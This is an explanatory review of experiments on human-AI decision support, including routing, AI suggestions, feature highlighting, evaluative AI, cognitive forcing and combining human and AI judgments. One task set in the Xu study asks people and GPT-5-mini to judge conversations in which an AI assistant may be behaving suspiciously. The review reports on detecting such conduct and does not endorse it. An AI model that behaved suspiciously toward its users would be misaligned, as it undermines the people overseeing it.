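Narrowing the choices too far can make people feel less autonomous. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people whom the AI left with a single action made better and faster decisions than people with two, four or six, but they felt less autonomous than all the other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. When only one action is available, the AI has already done most of the deciding, so the higher accuracy probably reflects the AI's performance more than the person's.

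### Two suggestions from a language model

When a question has no fixed set of options, a language model can make a short list of its own best guesses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists as part of a study of 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered factual research, long texts, graduate-level science, puzzles, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. The 420 people who answered without the study's help were not experts, but they could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

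Xu and colleagues first tried routing by confidence. They left out 300 questions that were too easy for GPT-5-mini, used 40% of the rest to set the rules, and tested the rules on the remaining 952. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, the majority answer among people got 49.9%, and the best routing rule got 69.3%. The best rule got only about four more questions right than the AI alone, too few to rule out chance.

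People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing of each question to a person or the AI could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions to route to people. For the suspicious conversations, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then gave people help with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. A new group of 46 people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the AI. The improvement was smaller for majority answers, from 35.2% to 38.5%. People clearly gained from seeing the suggestions, but a lead of less than one percentage point over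 the AI is very weak evidence of synergy.

| | People without help | People with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the second row could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, so many seem to have treated the list as an ordinary recommendation plus a backup.

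Suggestions helped most when people could check them with little effort. For example, readers of a long story could use a suggested answer to work out which passage to look for. On tedious questions, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, a wrong suggestion gave people a reason to skip the work. Every list contained two answers, however uncertain the AI was, so people couldn't use a list's length to judge when to look further.

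### Picking out what to look at

An AI can also select the evidence and leave the answer entirely to the person. A manager with hundreds of job applications, for example, might see only the few facts about each applicant that an algorithm selects as most important. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, April 2026) presents a mathematical model of this arrangement. The algorithm has access to every fact about a case and shows the person a limited number of them. The person infers the rest and decides.

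Guo and Spiess see two advantages in having an algorithm highlight facts instead of recommending a decision. The person can combine the facts with things the algorithm doesn't know, and can check them against the file, because the algorithm only selects facts from it. A highlighted fact is therefore as accurate as the record it comes from, while a language model's summary might contain errors.

The algorithm's choice of which facts to highlight also carries information, which readers can miss. Guo and Spiess distinguish naive readers, who use the highlighted facts to estimate everything else but ignore why the algorithm chose them, from sophisticated readers, who know the selection rule and draw conclusions from it. Their first example, which is easy to adapt to hiring, shows how badly a naive reader can do.

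Suppose every applicant has either zero or one reference and either zero or nine years of experience, with all four combinations equally common. The algorithm can show the manager only one of the two numbers. It shows the number of references if their sum is odd, and the years of experience otherwise.

A manager who knows this rule can always work out the hidden number. If the screen shows one reference, the sum must be odd, so the applicant has no experience. A naive manager who sees the same screen assumes the average, 4.5 years, and is wrong by 4.5 years. When the screen shows the experience instead, the naive manager is wrong by half a reference. The average squared error is (4.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 10.25. If the algorithm had shown everyone's experience, the average squared error would have been 0.25.

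Facts can mislead a naive reader even without such a contrived rule. For example, if two diseases never occur together and a patient is equally likely to have the first, the second or neither, a doctor who sees no test results puts the chance of each disease at one in three. If the patient has neither, the total squared error is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the algorithm reveals only that the patient doesn't have the first disease, the doctor raises the chance of the second to one in two, and the error grows to 0.25. The doctor reasoned correctly from that fact, but the algorithm could have avoided the increase in error by revealing nothing.

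Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. Finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard, meaning no known method efficiently solves every large version of the problem, and such a rule can confuse anyone who doesn't know it. For naive readers, a simple method often works well: add one fact at a time, each time the one that most improves the reader's understanding of the case, and stop when another fact would make that understanding worse.

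The simulation used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The simulated reader had to estimate a home's value and its other characteristics from the facts shown. A reader with no facts would have an error of 1.

| Facts shown to a naive reader | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten chosen separately for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| As many as helped, typically 25 | 0.13 |

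Ten well-chosen facts therefore led to better estimates than all 43. But the algorithm in this simulation had the owner's valuation of each home and selected facts that brought the reader's estimate closer to it. The advantage over showing all the facts may depend largely on access to that valuation, and if an algorithm had it in practice, the reader wouldn't need to estimate it. The simulation also had no human participants, so we don't know whether real readers are closer to the naive or the sophisticated kind.

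### Giving people the subtasks the AI is unsure of

The person can also supply part of the answer and leave the AI to put it together. Xu and colleagues tested this on the same difficult questions, with another 59 people:

1. GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered every subtask and stated its confidence.
3. A person had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and could also correct the others.
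4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

About a fifth of the subtasks went to people. Overall, this method got 26.3% of individual answers right, slightly fewer than people got without help. The next table shows how many of the 122 questions each arrangement got right by majority vote, calculated from the percentages Xu and colleagues report.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
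|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious behaviour by an AI | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting questions into subtasks worked best on factual research. For example, to find out who won the election in the year a certain politician was born, someone has to look up the year and then the winner. A person can do either search without seeing the whole problem. People were given nearly half of the subtasks in this category, and the combined result was better than that of the AI alone or people alone, though it beat people alone by only two questions.

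On long texts, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so the improvement there is not evidence that sharing the work between people and AI helps. GPT-5-mini did almost all of the subtasks and got exactly as many questions right as it did without them.

The graduate-level science questions often required considering several constraints at once. Sometimes GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with high confidence, asked the person nothing and still reached the wrong conclusion. Its final step could not detect an error in an earlier one. For some logic puzzles, it translated each clue into symbols but never made solving the puzzle a subtask.

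The subtask method failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour for a simpler reason. GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it, so no subtask asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Better instructions might fix this. Excluding those 17 questions still leaves little sign of an overall benefit, as the subtask method got 36 of the other 105 right, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the AI.

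Xu and colleagues propose that subtasks cause less overreliance than suggestions because people don't see the AI's answers. But their paper describes a screen that showed the AI's answer to each subtask. People who answered subtasks did no better than unaided people on the questions the AI got right, but that could also be because the method often produced poor subtasks.

### Asking only for what the AI doesn't know

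In the subtask method, the AI's confidence determines what people are asked. A designer can instead ask people directly for information that the AI lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two ways of asking. People either estimate the outcome themselves (a direct forecast) or say how much they think the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information it lacks (a private information adjustment).

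An algorithm might forecast from past sales that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, while the manager knows about an outdoor festival that should add another 20. To forecast total sales directly, the manager has to estimate both normal sales and the effect of the festival. If the manager misremembers normal sales as 85, the forecast is 105, and the algorithm can't separate the festival's effect from the manager's error. If the manager is asked only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast, the manager adds 20 and the forecast becomes 120.

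The paper proves that the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Its advantage grows as people make larger errors in using the data the algorithm already has, because the adjustment leaves those errors out. It shrinks as their errors about their private information grow, since these affect both kinds of answer. A perfectly consistent manager would do equally well with either question. For example, if the manager always underestimated normal sales by 15, the algorithm could learn to add 15 back.

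Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. But people may find it hard to adjust in this way when they have the final say. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose the manager always gives each prediction half the weight. In an ordinary week, a poor guess of 90 pulls a good forecast of 100 down to 95. In the festival week, a good estimate of 120 becomes 110, because the forecast doesn't account for the festival. Guo and Spiess cite this work as showing that people do this less when they can see which features the algorithm uses.

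Sometimes people can't put what they know into a number. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. The algorithm can then use the doctor's overall judgment as an input. It can compare past patients who look identical in its data, as Alur and colleagues did, to learn for which kinds of patient the doctor's judgment is informative, and use that judgment only for them. The doctor doesn't need to know when the algorithm is wrong, but has to give an opinion before seeing the algorithm's answer, because otherwise the opinion may just repeat that answer.

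## Does it help if the AI gives evidence, questions or objections instead of an answer?

An AI can give people evidence, questions or objections and leave the conclusion to them. People then tend to follow the AI less often when it is wrong, but they also benefit less when it is right. In several experiments these two effects roughly cancelled out, and which one is larger seems to depend on how accurate the AI is.

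### The case against recommendations

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives reasons for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most decision-support systems resemble Bluster, and has two objections to them.

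One objection to recommendations is that they take control away from the person, because the system chooses which option to discuss. Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma and explains its answer to a doctor who suspects something else. The explanation may cover why melanoma is more likely than the doctor's diagnosis, but it won't include the evidence for the doctor's diagnosis.

The second objection is that recommendations don't fit the way people reason. A doctor who notices a puzzling symptom thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each one, and settles on one until new evidence turns up. Given a recommendation, the doctor has to explain the AI's answer as well as the symptom. Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. The trainees who did best formed an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea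 did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better.

Evaluative AI, Miller's alternative to giving an answer, helps people test hypotheses. The person proposes a hypothesis and the AI gives the evidence for and against it. In a prototype for skin lesions, the system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

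Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. He acknowledges that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that weighing several hypotheses probably takes more mental effort. An AI that can estimate how strongly each fact supports each diagnosis can usually combine those estimates into an answer, so the person can improve on that answer only by combining the evidence better or having information the AI lacks.

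### How to weigh evidence

Evaluative AI needs a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence:

weight = ln [P(evidence given the hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence given that the hypothesis is false)]

If 60% of patients with a disease have a rash and 20% of other patients do, a rash has a weight of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference.

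The weight measures how much a finding should change someone's opinion, so the probability of the disease also depends on how common the disease is. If 10% of patients have it, the odds before any findings are 1 to 9. The rash triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The weights are logarithms, so adding a weight multiplies the odds. The table adds one finding at a time.

| Finding | Patients with the disease | Other patients | Weight | Total weight | Probability of disease |
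|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0 | 10% |
| Rash | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 25% |
| Fever | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 1.79 | 40% |
| Normal blood test | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 0.41 | 14% |

Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Suppose the system lists "rash" and "red patches" separately, although they are the same sign. Adding both weights gives 2.2 and a probability of 50%, but the correct probability is still 25%. The same double-counting misled the radiologists who used CheXpert. To avoid it, the system has to calculate the weight of the second finding only among patients who have the first.

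The mistake is harder to spot with three or more hypotheses. Le and colleagues' system sorted houses into low, medium and high prices, and assumed that a house's features were independent within each price range. But the houses that aren't medium-priced include both cheap and expensive ones. If the cheap ones tend to be old and badly built, and the expensive ones new and well built, then age and building quality are correlated in this combined group. Adding their weights for or against "medium" therefore counts some of the same information twice.

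A person can also correct a weight. In an example from Le and colleagues, dense hair in a skin image has a large weight, perhaps because of a quirk in the data. A clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis should treat its weight as zero.

### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues found that evaluative AI improved people's decisions about house prices. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, November 2024) reported no significant improvement when people estimated incomes.

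| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify 12 houses as low, medium or high in price from six features | Estimate how likely each of four people is to earn more than the median, from 20 characteristics |
| Participants | 302 people in the US, UK and Australia | 375 people in Germany |
| AI | Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | Logistic regression, a standard statistical model |
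| AI's accuracy | Right on 6 of the 12 houses | Right on 15 of the 20 people in the pool |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |
| Evidence | Partly in view from the start | Hidden until the participant clicked |

Le and colleagues compared three groups. One saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without learning which answer it supported. The third, the evaluative group, could see evidence for and against all three price ranges. Participants also rated how likely each price range was. The Brier score in the next table is the average squared gap between the likelihood people gave their answer and the result (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong), so lower scores are better.

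| | Recommendation and evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group scored better by a statistically significant margin and took no extra time. But every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by giving every answer a 50% likelihood. Because no group worked without the AI, the experiment can't show whether people did better with it than they would have alone.

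The researchers had also chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If the AI were more accurate and the rates in the table stayed the same, people who saw recommendations would give more right answers than the evaluative group once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. If some didn't, the threshold would be lower.

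The AI's evidence could mislead people, just as a recommendation can. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices, and those in the evaluative group used the AI's evidence more often than the rest. But for one expensive house, all the evidence supported "medium", and participants wrongly chose it.

Kornowicz's experiment had five groups. The evidence came from SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs, and GPT-4o turned the results into text to go with the charts. The evidence-only group saw the evidence immediately, while the evaluative group had to click one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

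| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |
| AI alone | 0.178 | – |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences in score could be due to chance. It also took about ten seconds longer than the group without AI, a significant difference, although all groups reported similar mental effort. Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 opened both kinds of evidence every time. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that participants left some of the thinking to the AI, though they may have mentioned fewer characteristics because they were describing its evidence instead.

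The two results conflict less than they seem to. Evaluative AI did better than recommendations from an AI that was right half the time, but not better than those from one that was right three-quarters of the time. The number of options may also matter. When there are only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so examining both hypotheses adds little. Putting the evidence behind buttons probably reduced its use, and with only four estimates per person, Kornowicz's scores were noisy enough to hide a modest effect. The AI's accuracy is the best-supported explanation because another experiment varied it directly.

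### Recommender, analyzer or devil's advocate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics. In a pilot, people did this with about 80% accuracy. Half of the conditions used an AI that was right 90% of the time, based on the 2018 language model BERT, and the other half used a simpler one that was right 65% of the time. Participants knew the figure for their AI. They always answered first, then received help in one of three forms, then gave a final answer:

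- The **recommender** showed the AI's answer and highlighted words for and against it.
- The **analyzer** highlighted words for and against each category, and marked the two likeliest categories without choosing between them.
- The **devil's advocate** highlighted only words that counted against the person's answer and suggested another category to consider, even when the AI's own answer was the same as the person's.

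When the AI was 90% accurate, people were most accurate with the recommender, and its lead over both the analyzer and the devil's advocate was statistically significant. When the AI was 65% accurate, people were most accurate with the analyzer, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. In the calculation from Le and colleagues' rates, recommendations overtook evidence at an AI accuracy of about 76%, which is between the two accuracies tested here. But the experiment had little more than 20 people in each condition, too few to show at what accuracy the best role changes.

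The devil's advocate objected to every answer, so people couldn't use an objection to judge whether they were wrong. Someone who got 16 of 20 items right would hear 16 unhelpful objections. With the weaker AI, people with the devil's advocate were less likely than those with the recommender to end up wrong when the AI was wrong, but more likely to when it was right. They were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was, and with the 90%-accurate AI they found it more mentally demanding than the analyzer. People liked both the recommender and the analyzer when the AI was accurate, and preferred the analyzer when it wasn't.

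Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI switch roles from case to case, giving a recommendation when it is confident and an analysis when it is not. They did not test this approach, which would need the AI's confidence to be well calibrated.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two designs can produce the same accuracy but lead people to make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026) tested for this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked them to judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help. Others saw recommendations that GPT-4 had produced in advance and that were 70% accurate, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had the tools but no recommendation.

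Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish a real theme from a false one (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they require before they answer "present" (the criterion, c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person reports, and F is the share of absent themes that they report. Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Someone who reports 84% of real themes and 16% of absent ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Someone who reports 93% and 31% has the same d′ but a c of −0.5. The second person distinguishes real themes from absent ones equally well but needs less evidence to answer "present".

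Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation than for people who had no help. Relative to the same no-help group, it was 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and 0.21 lower when it came with exploration tools. For people who had the tools but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. They spent 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion.

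Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But whether a lower standard is worse depends on the decision. It would be dangerous for an investigator who might accuse an innocent person, but it could be an improvement for someone screening for a treatable disease. At baseline, people in their analysis were very cautious (a criterion of 1.16) and missed many real themes. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small, given a standard error of 0.06 on each figure, so the contrast with a plain recommendation is weaker than the one with an explained recommendation.

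### Delaying the answer

A system can also make people think before they see its answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates while preserving the flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to click to see its suggestion, some had to answer first (an AI-follow design), and some had to wait 30 seconds. The three versions did not differ significantly. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient.

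| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestions immediately. But they still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Even with forcing, people did worse than the AI alone.

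People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work (those with a high "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, the share of meals for which these people found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to about 6% could have been chance. Chappidi and colleagues add that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies, and they mention physicians who tire of alerts.

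In an emergency, the situation itself can cause the delay. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians from six health systems decided whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to each case under time pressure, with either no AI, a display that organized the information as it arrived, or the same display with a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

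Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both information and a recommendation as without AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), a result consistent with no benefit. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, clinicians moved on to the next case before it appeared. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared.

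Neither display slowed decisions. Eighteen clinicians considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them. One emergency physician found disagreement useful even when the AI might be wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found it "discomfiting".

### Asking questions and extending a plan

An AI can also turn its objection into a question. If someone argues that a diet works because one friend lost weight on it, the AI might ask whether one person's experience is enough to show that, instead of explaining that it isn't. In a 2023 experiment with 210 people, Danry and colleagues found that such questions helped people recognise logically flawed statements better than ordinary explanations or no feedback did. The questions also made people want to check other sources. But a question about an argument's weak point is a strong hint, so the method still depends on the AI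 finding the right weak point. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the design as an example for developers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

Some AI systems ask questions to help people make decisions that have no correct answer. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes a chatbot that helps students and junior researchers choose a research direction by asking about their interests. A test of accuracy would make little sense for such a choice.

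*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared recommendations with comments on the person's own reasoning. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old from 31 investment funds. Everyone used two assistants based on GPT-4o. One recommended funds when people pressed a button. For the other, people wrote down what they planned to do and why, and GPT-4o inserted comments into their text about risks, overlaps and gaps. It commented only once, so the person and the assistant could not revise their positions through discussion.

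| | Comments on the person's plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Mental effort (out of 100) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Felt they gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Average increase in countries invested in | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

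Writing the plan took about eight of the 17.5 minutes, but people's confidence beforehand matched their satisfaction afterwards. With recommendations, many were confident and then disappointed. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that the comments led to slightly better decisions, but the evidence is weak because they did no significance tests, results varied widely between people, and people spread their investments across industries slightly better with recommendations.

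In the interviews, people who were still making up their minds found comments useful, while those who had worked out a detailed plan tended to defend it. One admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. Recommendations came early enough to suggest new directions, but some people felt they followed them without thinking. Comments might therefore work better if people were asked for a rough plan instead of a finished one.

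### Learning when the AI withholds its answer

Withholding the answer might help people learn to make better decisions later, even if it doesn't improve their current ones. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which online participants made decisions about nutrition. People who saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people without AI. Those who decided first and then saw a recommendation showed no measurable learning, so deciding first may not be enough if a recommendation always follows.

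Giving an explanation instead of an answer works only if people can use the explanation on its own. Le and colleagues' participants often ignored the unlabelled evidence about houses, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported. Le and colleagues suggest the link between explanation and answer was clearer in the nutrition task.

Benk and Miller's experiment gives some further support. Participants judged ten word sets with outcome feedback, then ten without it. Sensitivity improved in every group, including the one without AI, and most among people who had exploration tools but no recommendation. But sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups overall. The experiment also compared two halves of one session, so it can't show whether people keep a skill for months or can use it without the AI.

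Evidence from workplaces is especially scarce. In *AI as a Sparring Partner*, Herrmann (2025) searched for research on AI that trains people by challenging them without overwhelming or boring them. Of the 650 papers found, only 16 examined the idea in any depth, and most of the literature neglected learning at work. One exercise Herrmann describes reverses the usual order, with the AI producing a solution first and the person then trying to improve on it substantially.

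## Does it help if the person and the AI judge separately and then compare or discuss?

After a person and an AI judge a case separately, a formula can combine their judgments, or the two can discuss their differences. Formulas have produced synergy (better results than either alone) on past cases, sometimes even when the person was the weaker judge. Discussion has so far produced, at best, augmentation (better results than the person alone, but not the AI alone).

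Separate judgments are valuable because agreement between them is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and always adopts it, they agree on every case, but the shared answer is right only 80% of the time. Most people follow an AI less closely, but any influence makes their agreement less informative.

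The radiologist and the AI disagree in the other 32% of cases, and each is then equally likely to be right. To choose between them, we need more information, such as how confident each one is.

### Combining two judgments by formula

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use a simple weighted vote. For a choice between answers A and B,

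evidence for A = (person's weight × person's confidence) + (AI's weight × AI's confidence)

Confidence counts as negative when a judge prefers B. A computer estimates the weights from past cases with known answers and gives larger weights to judges who are more accurate and better calibrated. The probability that A is right is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−evidence)). The full formula also has a constant, which matters little when the order of A and B is arbitrary.

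Suppose the AI's weight is 0.8, the person's is 0.5, and confidence runs from 1 to 3. If the AI prefers A with a confidence of 1 and the person prefers B with a confidence of 3, the evidence for A is (0.8 × 1) − (0.5 × 3) = −0.7. The probability of A is then 33%, so the pair answers B. If the AI's confidence is also 3, the evidence for A is (0.8 × 3) − (0.5 × 3) = 0.9, and the pair answers A. The pair follows the weaker judge only when that judge is confident and the stronger one isn't.

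Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on 171 neuroscientists. Each read three pairs of abstracts, one real and one with results altered by GPT-4, then chose the one they thought was real and rated their confidence. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, were slightly more accurate on the same task. Adding a neuroscientist's judgment improved the accuracy of each Llama model and of every combination of them, so there was synergy even though the neuroscientists were less accurate than the models. Adding a neuroscientist to a Llama model also helped more than adding another Llama model.

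When the formula ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. If two judges are choosing between two answers and every confidence is set to 1, the formula always picks the answer of the judge with the larger weight, so the other judge has no effect. Confidence made no such difference in a second task, labelling distorted photographs, where the machines were highly confident most of the time.

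Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than the neuroscientists, and they expect that the benefit of adding a person may shrink as models improve.

### How much weaker can the second judge be?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a weaker judge is worth adding. In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score. A judge's strength, s, is how far the right answer's score typically stands above the others, relative to the random variation in scores. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the two judges' scores rise and fall together. If a formula weights the scores ideally, the strength of the pair is

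√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

The next table applies this to an AI with a strength of 2. The correlations are close to Steyvers and colleagues' estimates of about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two machines.

| Partner for the AI | Partner's strength | Correlation | Strength of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar AI | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.17 |
| A person | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.28 |
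| A person | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.08 |
| A person | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.01 |

A person slightly weaker than the AI is a better partner for it than a second AI, because the person makes different errors. If the person's scores were as strongly correlated with the AI's as a second AI's would be, most of the gain would disappear. A person half as strong as the AI adds almost nothing, even though their scores are also less correlated with the AI's.

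In the data Steyvers and colleagues used, 145 people and five image classifiers designed in the 2010s sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The researchers checked whether a person paired with a classifier did better than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This is usually a harder test than synergy, since two judges of the same kind tend to do better than one. Mixed pairs beat both other kinds of pair only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

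It also helped to ask people how confident they were. On the most distorted photographs, a formula that used only the two answers was right 63.6% of the time. Adding people's confidence ratings (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both kinds of confidence and a correction for each judge's typical mistakes, accuracy reached 74.8%.

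### Pooling diagnoses

Diagnoses are harder to pool than photograph labels because there are thousands of possible answers and several names for many of them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used this method:

1. Physicians and language models separately list possible diagnoses, with the likeliest first.
2. Software matches different names for the same disease to one entry in a standard medical vocabulary.
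3. Each diagnosis gets a score from each list, equal to the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank. The weight depends on how accurate that source was on other cases.
4. The software adds up the scores and ranks the diagnoses again.

Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician has 0.8. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lungs second, while the physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1. The clot scores 1.3, with 0.5 from the model's second-place ranking and 0.8 from the physician, so it moves to the top without the physician needing to know what the model had missed or when to overrule it.

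Zöller and colleagues applied the method to 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform, for which physicians had given 40,762 lists of diagnoses. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or early 2024. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding physicians still produced synergy, improving the results of both individual models and all five combined.

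Extra opinions help even without an AI. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) found that pooled lists of diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' lists. Zöller and colleagues therefore compared groups of the same size. They found that adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians improved it more than adding another physician did.

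The mixed groups did well because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually listing it first. For the model with the fewest misses, one physician could therefore supply the missing diagnosis in roughly 10% to 13% of all cases. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models named it in 31% to 51% of those.

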